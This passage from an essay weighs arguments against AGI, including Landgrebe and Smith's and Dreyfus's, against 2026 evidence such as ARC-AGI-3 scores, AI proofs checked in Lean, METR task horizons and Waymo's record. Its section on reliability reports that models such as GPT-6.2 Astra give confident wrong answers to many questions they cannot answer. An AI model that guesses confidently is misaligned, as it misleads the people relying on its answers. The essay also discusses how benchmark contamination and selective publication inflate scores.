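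The gamble illustrates non-ergodicity well, but it doesn't show that non-ergodic processes resist modelling. Anyone who knows the two factors can calculate the average, the typical result and the chance of coming out ahead. A learning program could work out the factors from a few dozen rounds, and they would never change. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which in their view lack recurring patterns. Their argument therefore depends on this lack of patterns, which non-ergodicity alone doesn't establish. Human behaviour plainly has some patterns, so the dispute should be about whether it has enough of them to be modelled.

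Their argument about machine learning has a similar gap. A developer trains a model f on n examples, each of which pairs an input xᵢ with a correct output yᵢ, and adjusts the model to make its average error as small as possible:

average error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how wrong the model is on one example. According to statistical learning theory, a low average error on enough examples will usually carry over to new cases if those cases come from the same probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith say that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep producing situations outside the training distribution. Good results in training therefore don't guarantee good performance later.

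The lack of a guarantee does not prove that machines will fail. Landgrebe and Smith go further, though, and predict that machines will not cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training material. Read literally, this is false, because almost any long paragraph that a user types is a sequence nobody has written before, and chatbots answer it. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was not in any training data either, because nobody had found it. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that mathematics has fixed rules and so does not test how machines cope with open-ended life. The unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 are a better test, and GPT-6 Astra did well on them, although they are far simpler than an ordinary workplace.

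An unknown distribution is not in itself a mathematical barrier to learning. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) describes an ideal agent that starts out knowing nothing about its environment. The agent considers every computable hypothesis about the source of its observations, gives more weight to simpler ones, and adjusts the weights as evidence arrives. The method extends Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, whose forecasts converge on the true probabilities if some program could compute them. Nobody could use Hutter's agent as a blueprint, because it is uncomputable and the number of steps in its time-limited version grows exponentially with the length of the programs it considers.

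### Three answers to the physics argument

Landgrebe and Smith give three answers to the claim that physics makes the brain computable. One is that the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle is a conjecture, and that physics offers only incomplete models, mostly of artificial or idealised settings. They are right that the principle is unproven, but nobody has found a physical system that clearly violates it, and they don't identify any process in the brain that does.

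Their best answer is that nobody can obtain the brain's equations and starting state. That would mean describing the brain's interacting particles, roughly 10²⁶ by their count, and the surroundings with which it constantly exchanges energy and information. This rules out copying a brain particle by particle for the foreseeable future, but that matters for AGI only if a machine has to copy a brain in that much detail.

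Finally, they argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and would not be a predictive model of an open environment. But the person whose brain was simulated had no such model either. An exact simulation of a good engineer, connected to suitable inputs and outputs, would do good engineering, so if the simulation doesn't count as generally intelligent, the engineer doesn't either.

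### Copying a brain and matching what it does

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith say that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, disagrees. His *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) distinguishes between emulating a system, which means doing what it does in the same way, and simulating it, which only means producing the same results. For example, two programs can sort a list by different methods and end up with the same list. Rapaport thinks AGI requires only the results, and they don't have to match any particular person's, because people vary widely in intelligence and a machine only has to fall within the human range.

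Rapaport also objects to the book's standard of perfection. According to the book, for example, self-driving cars need reliability that only mathematical proof can provide. No such proof exists for human drivers, and he suggests counting serious accidents instead. Companies have since started running driverless taxis in several American cities without a mathematical proof of their reliability.

Landgrebe and Smith deny that their argument depends on perfection. They accept that people can make partial models of complex systems, but say that intelligence requires the whole system to work, because drugs and psychiatric illness impair it by disturbing only part of the brain. That evidence shows that the parts of a brain depend on one another, but not that a machine of another design needs the same parts. A digital clock, for example, keeps time without the gears that a mechanical clock needs.

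Rapaport's other main objection is to the word "impossible". Landgrebe and Smith say they mean it in the strict mathematical sense in which it is impossible for any algorithm to decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Turing proved that result, but they give no comparable proof. They mostly show that no existing kind of mathematics can model complex systems. They expect mathematicians to discover new kinds of models, but say that AGI would take a revolution that leading figures have ruled out, citing the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. He compares their case to arguing that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, when people might go by rocket.

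The comparison is a fair criticism of calling general AI "impossible", but it doesn't show how to build it. In 2023 Rapaport himself doubted that neural networks would be enough on their own, and expected engineers to combine them with programs that reason by explicit rules. So the two sides were closer on method than their conclusions suggest.

Conversation is an unusually clear test of whether engineers need a theory of what they want to reproduce. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that a machine would have to master human dialogue to count as AGI, and that no machine could. They claimed that dialogue does not fit any known type of mathematical model, that it varies too much for anyone to collect enough training data, and that speakers leave too much unsaid for a machine to learn the meaning from their words. By their standard, the machine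 should be able to talk about an open-ended variety of topics without its human partner having to make a special effort.

The best chatbots of 2026 meet that standard in most written conversations, and their developers built them without first working out a mathematical theory of dialogue. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, notes that people still disagree about whether language models have passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to both, and about whether passing would show intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith now describe language models as partial models and credit them with mostly correct syntax. The evidence warrants much more credit than that, because a system with only good syntax could not explain a tax form or find the mistake in a proof.

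### Whether people do any better

Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability. Simon asks what "adequately" could mean here. If it means doing as well as someone with accurate models of the weather, the stock market and elections, then people don't manage it. Nobody knows whether it will rain on a particular street at three o'clock a month from now, so people pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion. Most investors fail to beat the market.

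If acting sensibly only means getting by with rules of thumb, people do manage it, but there is no obvious reason why a computer couldn't, since rules of thumb are usually easy to compute. Landgrebe and Smith have replied that the argument Simon attacks is his own reconstruction, not theirs. They still need to explain how people act sensibly in a world that nobody can model. If people get by without an accurate model, machines might too.

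Simon also distinguishes predicting a system from simulating one. Forecasters can't say days in advance exactly which houses a hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a storm that behaves the way hurricanes do. Similarly, chaos in the brain might make it impossible to predict what one person will choose, but engineers might still be able to build something that chooses equally well. He compares this to the drum machines of the 1980s, which could not reproduce a human drummer's fine timing but were still good for making music.

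The drum machine is a better comparison than the hurricane. Its designers needed a sound that worked as music, and they could judge that by listening. The hurricane comparison makes the task look easier than it is, because meteorologists know the equations for moving air, while nobody has equations for thought.

### Skill without rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, had attacked the idea of machine intelligence from another direction in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Most AI researchers at the time assumed that intelligence consists of applying rules to symbols. Dreyfus thought this got skill wrong. An experienced driver doesn't consult a rule before changing gear, and rules need interpretation anyway. "Keep a safe distance", for instance, means something different on ice than in a traffic jam. A programmer could add rules about when each rule applies, but those would need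 further rules, without end. In Dreyfus's view, people escape this regress because their bodies, needs and years of practice let them simply see what matters in a situation.

Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his day, which failed badly at common sense. The best reply is that his argument applies only to machines that follow explicit rules. Chalmers points out that the brain could work without symbolic rules and still be a mechanical system, as a neural network is. Modern language models learn to interpret ambiguous sentences from examples, as Dreyfus said people do, without anyone writing down the rules.

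Dreyfus later doubted that neural networks would generalise from their examples as people do unless they shared much of the human brain's structure and the body's needs. Language models are evidence against this. They have no bodies, yet they generalise from text sensibly enough that people rely on them at work, although they make mistakes that no person would.

His argument is stronger for physical skills. Landgrebe and Smith go further and say nobody could ever obtain training data for practical intelligence, because it operates below the level of consciousness. But a machine can produce its own data by trial and error. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's cube, without anyone describing how the fingers should move. The skill transferred to a real hand, though it completed the hardest scrambles only about 20 percent of the time.

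### New uses for familiar objects

The computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman give a biological version of the objection in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). It concerns affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the uses an object offers a creature. A screwdriver can turn screws, open a tin of paint or prop up a window, and nobody could list all its uses in advance. Nor can anyone deduce a new use from the old ones. An engine block makes a good paperweight, and its corners can crack a coconut, but neither use follows from the other.

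They argue that organisms find such uses because organisms maintain themselves and therefore have goals of their own, which make some features of the world relevant to them. An algorithm can search only the possibilities that its programmers defined beforehand, so by this argument no algorithm will have the open-ended resourcefulness that general intelligence requires.

But a fixed set of symbols doesn't determine what people can say with it. English has 26 letters, and people use them to describe inventions that nobody had imagined when the alphabet took shape. People find new uses for symbols by guessing and trying things out, not by deduction, and a program can do the same.

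Some direct evidence comes from a 2023 study in which the psychologists Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini asked 256 people and three chatbots for creative uses for a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' ideas scored higher on average, though the best human ideas matched or beat the chatbots' ideas. The scores measure only suggestions, not success with real objects, and the chatbots may have adapted many of their suggestions from human writing.

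The point about goals is harder to answer. A program gets its goals from developers and users, and nothing is at stake for it the way food is for an animal. That may affect how machines behave when nobody tells them what to look for. But many people do skilled and inventive work toward goals their employer sets, so it isn't clear that general ability depends on having goals of one's own.

### Brain emulation in 2026

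Most of these objections have little force against an emulation of a brain, which would have whatever the original needed for thought. Researchers are still a long way from building one. Under the strict definition in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), an emulation must reproduce a brain's behaviour through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary would not meet this definition. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one.

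An emulation requires a map of the brain's wiring, recordings of its activity and a computer model that combines them. Mapping has advanced fastest. Reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 for the first complete wiring map, of the 302-neuron roundworm *C. elegans*, and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion, and large mammalian neurons are harder to trace than those of a larval fish.

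Recording neural activity is further behind. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, as of 2025, no method could capture every electrical pulse from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. Researchers also can't yet use a wiring map to predict how the neurons will behave. The map shows which cells connect, but usually not the molecules that determine how strongly one cell affects another, and most models leave out the chemicals that change the activity of whole circuits. Researchers very rarely have both a wiring map and activity recordings from the same animal.

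A model based on the wiring of a fruit fly's brain can reproduce some of the fly's behavior. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems demonstrated a simulated fly whose movements come from a model of 139,255 neurons and the about 50 million synapses that connect them. Each model neuron adds up incoming signals, which gradually leak away, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae in a simulated world. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), however, it cannot form memories, because the model has no rules for changing the strength of its connections. A human emulation with the same defect could not learn new things, such as the layout of an office.

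Researchers have already run highly simplified simulations approaching the scale of a human brain on large computer clusters, and the main difficulty now is getting the data to make such models behave like anyone's brain. A Stanford project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain may provide some of that data. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to train its model on data collected over five years, and that questions remain about whether the project is feasible or useful.

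Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, and still list validated emulations of the worm, the zebrafish larva and the fruit fly as future work. The developers of systems like Astra did not need a map of anyone's brain, so we can infer very little from slow progress in mapping brains about how far their methods can go. That slow progress would be good evidence that AGI is a long way off if emulation were the only route to it.

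## What tests and use of current AI systems show about their limits

Most researchers who doubt that current methods lead to AGI name a specific ability that the resulting systems lack. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, thought these systems could not handle a truly new problem or learn a rule from a few examples. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute has asked whether they grasp abstract concepts or only find shortcuts to the right answer. Marcus stresses that they are unreliable, and LeCun stresses that they lack knowledge of the physical world. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, objects that language models stop learning once they are released. Many critics add that AI systems lose track of what they are doing on long projects. Researchers can test all of these claims, and the results for some changed completely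 during 2026.

### Unfamiliar puzzles

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules require little more than counting, symmetry and the idea of an object, so training on most of the internet should not help much. OpenAI's GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5 percent in 2024. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model, which reasons at length before answering, reached 87.5 percent using a great deal of computation.

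Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, released a harder set of grid puzzles in 2025. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, instead uses small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. Scores depend partly on how many actions the player uses compared with people. Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* reported that people solved the games reliably while every leading model scored under 1 percent. The latest results are on ARC Prize's leaderboard.

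| Test | What the solver does | Early result | Best result, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infers a rule from a few pairs of grids | 0 percent (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5 percent |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with rules that interact | Single digits | 95.8 percent |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Learns a game without instructions | 0.37 percent (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 100 percent (GPT-6.2) |

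Nearly all the progress on ARC-AGI-3 came in one summer. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43 percent in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78 percent and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent in early September.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the games' levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median for each level from those who finished it. It had expected that even an AI that solved the games would need far more exploration than a person.

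The result does not apply to AI in general. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in October but 5.81 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and a small model from the company Thinking Machines scored 81.7 percent and 2.55 percent on the same tests in November. Anyone who said in 2025 that solving grid puzzles did not prove a general ability to learn was right about these models. But the best systems now have both skills, so current methods can produce them.

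Mitchell's question about shortcuts is harder to settle with a score. In 2025 she and her colleagues gave models a simpler set of grid puzzles, ConceptARC, and asked them to state the rule they had used. Some models matched human accuracy when they received the grids as text, but their rules often relied on superficial features and captured the intended concept less often than people's rules did. Astra's notes on ARC-AGI-3 look better than those rules. Astra used its own shorthand to record objects, their interactions, and which moves to make in what order. In a maze game where ARC Prize also let it run code, it wrote a route finder, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. These are selected examples, though, and nobody has scored Astra's notes as systematically as Mitchell's team scored the models' rules.

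ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it does not call Astra AGI. ARC Prize's games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals. Real life is open-ended, and the hard part is often deciding what the goal should be.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025 a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues), which many sceptics took as proof that "reasoning" models do not reason. The team chose puzzles they could make harder in small steps. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023.

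The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method did not help. Marcus called the paper a "knockout blow" to hopes of reaching AGI with language models alone, and pointed out that ordinary programs had been able to solve the puzzle since the 1950s.

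Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Anthropic's model Claude as a co-author. Lawsen later said that it had started as a joke and contained errors, but two of its objections were good. Apple had required models to write out every move, and some stopped because the list was getting too long, although they could write a short program that produced it. Apple had also marked models as failing versions of a river-crossing puzzle that have no solution. In July 2025 Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they used only solvable versions of the river crossing, a model solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travellers. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still failed at around eight disks, even when they worked in shorter stages, so the length of the answer could not fully explain the failures.

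The paper therefore found that the models of early 2025 had a real weakness in carrying out long procedures without a mistake. It did not show that this weakness was permanent, and the mathematical results of 2026 make that unlikely. The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines, and a single invalid step would have made it fail. Claude had a proof checker to catch its mistakes, a tool that Apple's test did not allow. This difference matters for understanding how a language model works internally, but much less for whether AGI is achievable, because people also use paper and computers for calculations of that length.

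### When scores mislead

Rising test scores are good evidence of ability only if the tests measure what they appear to measure. Landgrebe and Smith argue that they often don't, and their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real software problems from public projects. A model has to change the code so that it passes the project's own tests. Developers usually reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked, and the best models scored around 80 percent.

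In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting this score. It had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found that 59.4 percent had serious flaws, including tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, presumably because the problems and their answers were online when the companies gathered training data, which is known as contamination.

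The audit examined only problems that the model had failed, so the 59.4 percent figure does not show that most of the benchmark was broken. It represents about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 percent. Tests that reject correct solutions lower a model's score, while memorised answers raise it, so a score of 80 percent could have been too low or too high.

Landgrebe and Smith then compare it with SWE-bench Pro, a harder test that includes private code, on which leading models scored only about 23 percent at its release. They admit that the added difficulty explains part of the drop. The 23 percent figure is also out of date. Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* reported 80.3 percent for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The low score is therefore no longer evidence that models cannot cope with unfamiliar code, though the higher score doesn't prove that the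 newer test is sound.

Even an uncontaminated test can fail to measure part of what a job requires. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was poor or ignored the project's conventions.

Landgrebe and Smith trace these problems to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They cite Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Singh and colleagues found that some companies had privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result. This inflates a rating even without any other cheating. If ten versions are equally good and their ratings differ only by chance, the highest rating will on average be about one and a half standard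 deviations above their true level.

ARC-AGI-3 is less exposed to contamination because ARC Prize doesn't publish the games it uses for the main score. But OpenAI advertised Astra's result at its launch, and a company can train a model on similar games without seeing the hidden ones. Some of the summer's gain may have come from such training.

### The mathematics of 2026

In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) notes that those problems have known answers, so it was unclear whether AI would be useful in research. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about points on a plane, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might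 eclipse them*. Erdős thought that the number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart could grow only barely faster than the number of points, but the model found arrangements with more such pairs than his conjecture allowed.

The Navier–Stokes result followed in September. The equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop a point where the equations break down. OpenAI's proof showed that it can, at least if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that the proof relied on an approach developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and that OpenAI spent at least $15 million on computation. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result in November.

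On 6 October OpenAI published 372 results from an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, 63 percent of the results were full solutions and another 27 percent solved special cases. On that count, the model fully solved about 6 percent of the problems it attempted. Leech and colleagues consider at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all the results came from one AI agent working from one prompt.

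The most famous result came on 20 November, when Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how closely a standard formula estimates the number of primes below a given number. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below one trillion, and the formula is off by only 38,263. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the given number.

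In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that AI alone or people with heavy AI assistance had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than that from 1992 to 2025, and never more than four in a single year. Among the top 300 problems, only about a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of the human results of the previous decade.

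### Why proofs are better evidence than scores

Alpöge wrote his proof in Lean, the proof-checking language, and people could therefore check it without trusting him, Anthropic or Claude. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, a shared library in which experts had already checked it.
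2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the proof was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step. Two of them come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

The proof also had to avoid hidden assumptions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

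The usual complaints about benchmarks don't apply here. Claude could not have memorised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had one. A badly written test can accept a wrong answer, but a wrong proof would have passed only if all the checkers had made compatible mistakes. Goodhart's law applies when the measure differs from the goal, and here passing the check is the same as proving the theorem, as long as the statement is correct.

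The October results are less certain. Only 42 percent came with a complete Lean proof, and four days after the release, when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, though Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in research mathematics.

Some sceptics accept the proofs but doubt that they are original. In *「超知能」近づく？*, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender (2026) argued in September, before the October results, that AI's mathematical achievements were less novel than they looked. The mathematician Roman Sauer's reaction to those results, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), shows why originality is difficult to judge. OpenAI's model solved two problems using Sauer's favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object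 with another from a distant field, and two papers that applied it. The problems had almost nothing else in common. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative", although one could say that the model only recombined human ideas. He also remarked that mathematicians themselves tend to reuse a few tricks throughout their careers.

The results are enough to reject the claim that current methods cannot reason their way to something new, and they are strong evidence against the claim that AI cannot sustain a long argument. They are weaker evidence about whether AI can explain its proofs to people. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof, but *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that it passed 250,000 pages before he dismissed it as an "unreadable travesty of slop". People also helped direct the work. *AI-assisted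 proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes Alpöge guiding the search from a simpler setting, with Claude making a crucial suggestion late on.

Aaronson accuses sceptics of a "shell game" in which they dismiss each achievement and promise to reconsider after the next one. The accusation is fair against anyone who would have called a proof of the Riemann hypothesis decisive in 2020 but dismisses it now. It does not apply to every remaining objection, because critics raised concerns about reliability, learning on the job and physical skill long before 2026.

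### Long tasks and judgment

The best-known measure of how much work an AI can do by itself comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and times them, or estimates the time if nobody has done the task. It then gives the tasks to a model and, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, fits a curve to the successes and failures. One way to write the curve is:

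P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the model's horizon, and b determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success.

In March 2025 the leading model could finish tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, and this time horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

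These numbers are much less exact than they sound. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, METR (2026) had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the rest. METR still had this difficulty in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated its estimates and reported that such capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

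A doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens the case for extending one straight trend line from 2019 into the future. It does not make recent gains look smaller, because the leading models passed the easier range some time ago.

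A more serious problem is that most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check. The November update added more open-ended work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's researchers judged none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor was not surprised that the models fell short on open-ended tasks, and said that understanding why will take much more research.

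The way developers train these systems plausibly explains why they do better on tasks with checkable answers than on tasks that require judgment. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming, where a computer can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded. Rewarding a model for choosing a good research question is harder, because it may take years to find out whether the question was good. If this is the main reason, the gap could persist for as long as judgment remains hard to score, even if performance on checkable tasks keeps improving quickly.

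Current AI systems have also fallen short in tests on real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. R&D World describes a trial in which AI agents had six days and $3,000 each to carry out research. They reviewed the literature competently, ran experiments and wrote papers, but kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and their papers were rated "reject" or "strong reject".

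Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how people inside OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure and 41 times longer than Google's. He extrapolated from a general index of AI ability rather than METR's direct measurements, which may explain part of the gap, but only a very large error could explain a factor of 33. Employees' requests are also messier than test tasks and depend on things nobody wrote down, which is a good reason not to read "a week of human work" as "a week of any employee's work".

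### Reliability

METR's curve also gives a rough idea of how much shorter tasks must be if users want them done correctly more than half the time. 虎嗅网 reported that Astra had a 50 percent chance of success on 12-hour tasks and an 80 percent chance on 70-minute tasks. Both lengths are shorter than the more recent estimate of a working week. These figures imply a b of about 0.6. If the same curve held at higher success rates, Astra would reach 95 percent only on tasks of about five minutes. This is a rough extrapolation, but it explains how a system that can do impressive things may still need constant supervision.

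AI models would be more useful if they declined to answer when they were likely to be wrong. AA-Omniscience, a test that the firm Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025, has 6,000 factual questions and lets a model decline to answer. Correct answers add to the score and wrong ones subtract from it, so a model scores above zero only if it gives more correct answers than wrong ones. Only three models did so in the first round.

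Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly where it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In November 2026 the firm put this rate at 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. If a model with that rate got 60 of 100 questions right, it would give wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40 and decline to answer about 16. The firm's figures for other leading models that autumn were 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

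Marcus's complaint about reliability is therefore still justified for some of the most capable models. But the spread from 4 to 59 percent suggests that developers can reduce confident guessing and that it isn't inherent in the technology. A low rate doesn't show that a model answers many questions correctly, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Admitting ignorance about a fact is also easier than noticing, days into a project, that the plan was a mistake.

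### Learning on the job

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, Sutton argued that language models cannot gradually learn from feedback on their mistakes, as a new employee does. He said they learn to imitate what people wrote and have no goal in the world, so they have no success or failure to learn from. He expected systems that learn continually from their own experience to replace language models.

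Developers now follow much of what Sutton recommends by using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from the outcomes. But nearly all of this learning happens before release. A released model's internal settings are usually fixed, so it can adapt only through what it reads during a task and any notes that it or its software keeps.

On ARC-AGI-3, Astra learned each game as it played, which is a form of learning from experience. It scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. When the software also preserved its hidden reasoning, it scored 99.9 percent and took much less time. This suggests that Astra could learn what it needed but often didn't record it in its notes.

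A game is also much shorter than a job. The agents in the six-day research trial struggled to use reviewers' comments, a kind of learning that employers expect. Researchers don't have a test of learning over months that is as well established as ARC-AGI, and for now this is one of the stronger objections to calling current systems AGI. Answering it may not require a new kind of AI, since better memory made a large difference to Astra's score without any change to the model.

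### Physical skill

Robots have improved more slowly than chatbots. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated a robot that tidied kitchens and bedrooms, though not always successfully, in homes it had not encountered in training. In that year's BEHAVIOR challenge, where simulated robots attempt 50 household chores, the winning team scored about 26 percent, including credit for partly finished chores. The result was far short of Marcus's competent cook, though progress on ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly such scores can go out of date.

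Driverless cars have a longer record. In 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself about 140 miles across the Mojave Desert, and the best entrant travelled a little over seven. By November 2026 Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. According to Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, reported in *Fortune*, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

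The same month, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides across the country but kept operating on city streets.

LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Waymo's record supports his point that machines learn less efficiently than people, since its cars had driven far more miles than any person does in a lifetime and still misread a situation that most learners would understand. But the record also shows that a machine can become safer than people at a physical task without learning as efficiently as they do. Whether the same approach would work for cooking, nursing or plumbing depends largely on the cost of collecting data and running the machines.

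## Computing power, energy, data and money as limits

Developers have bought much of the progress in AI with larger and larger amounts of compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and compared their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. As long as the models had enough data and were large enough, the loss followed a simple law:

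loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

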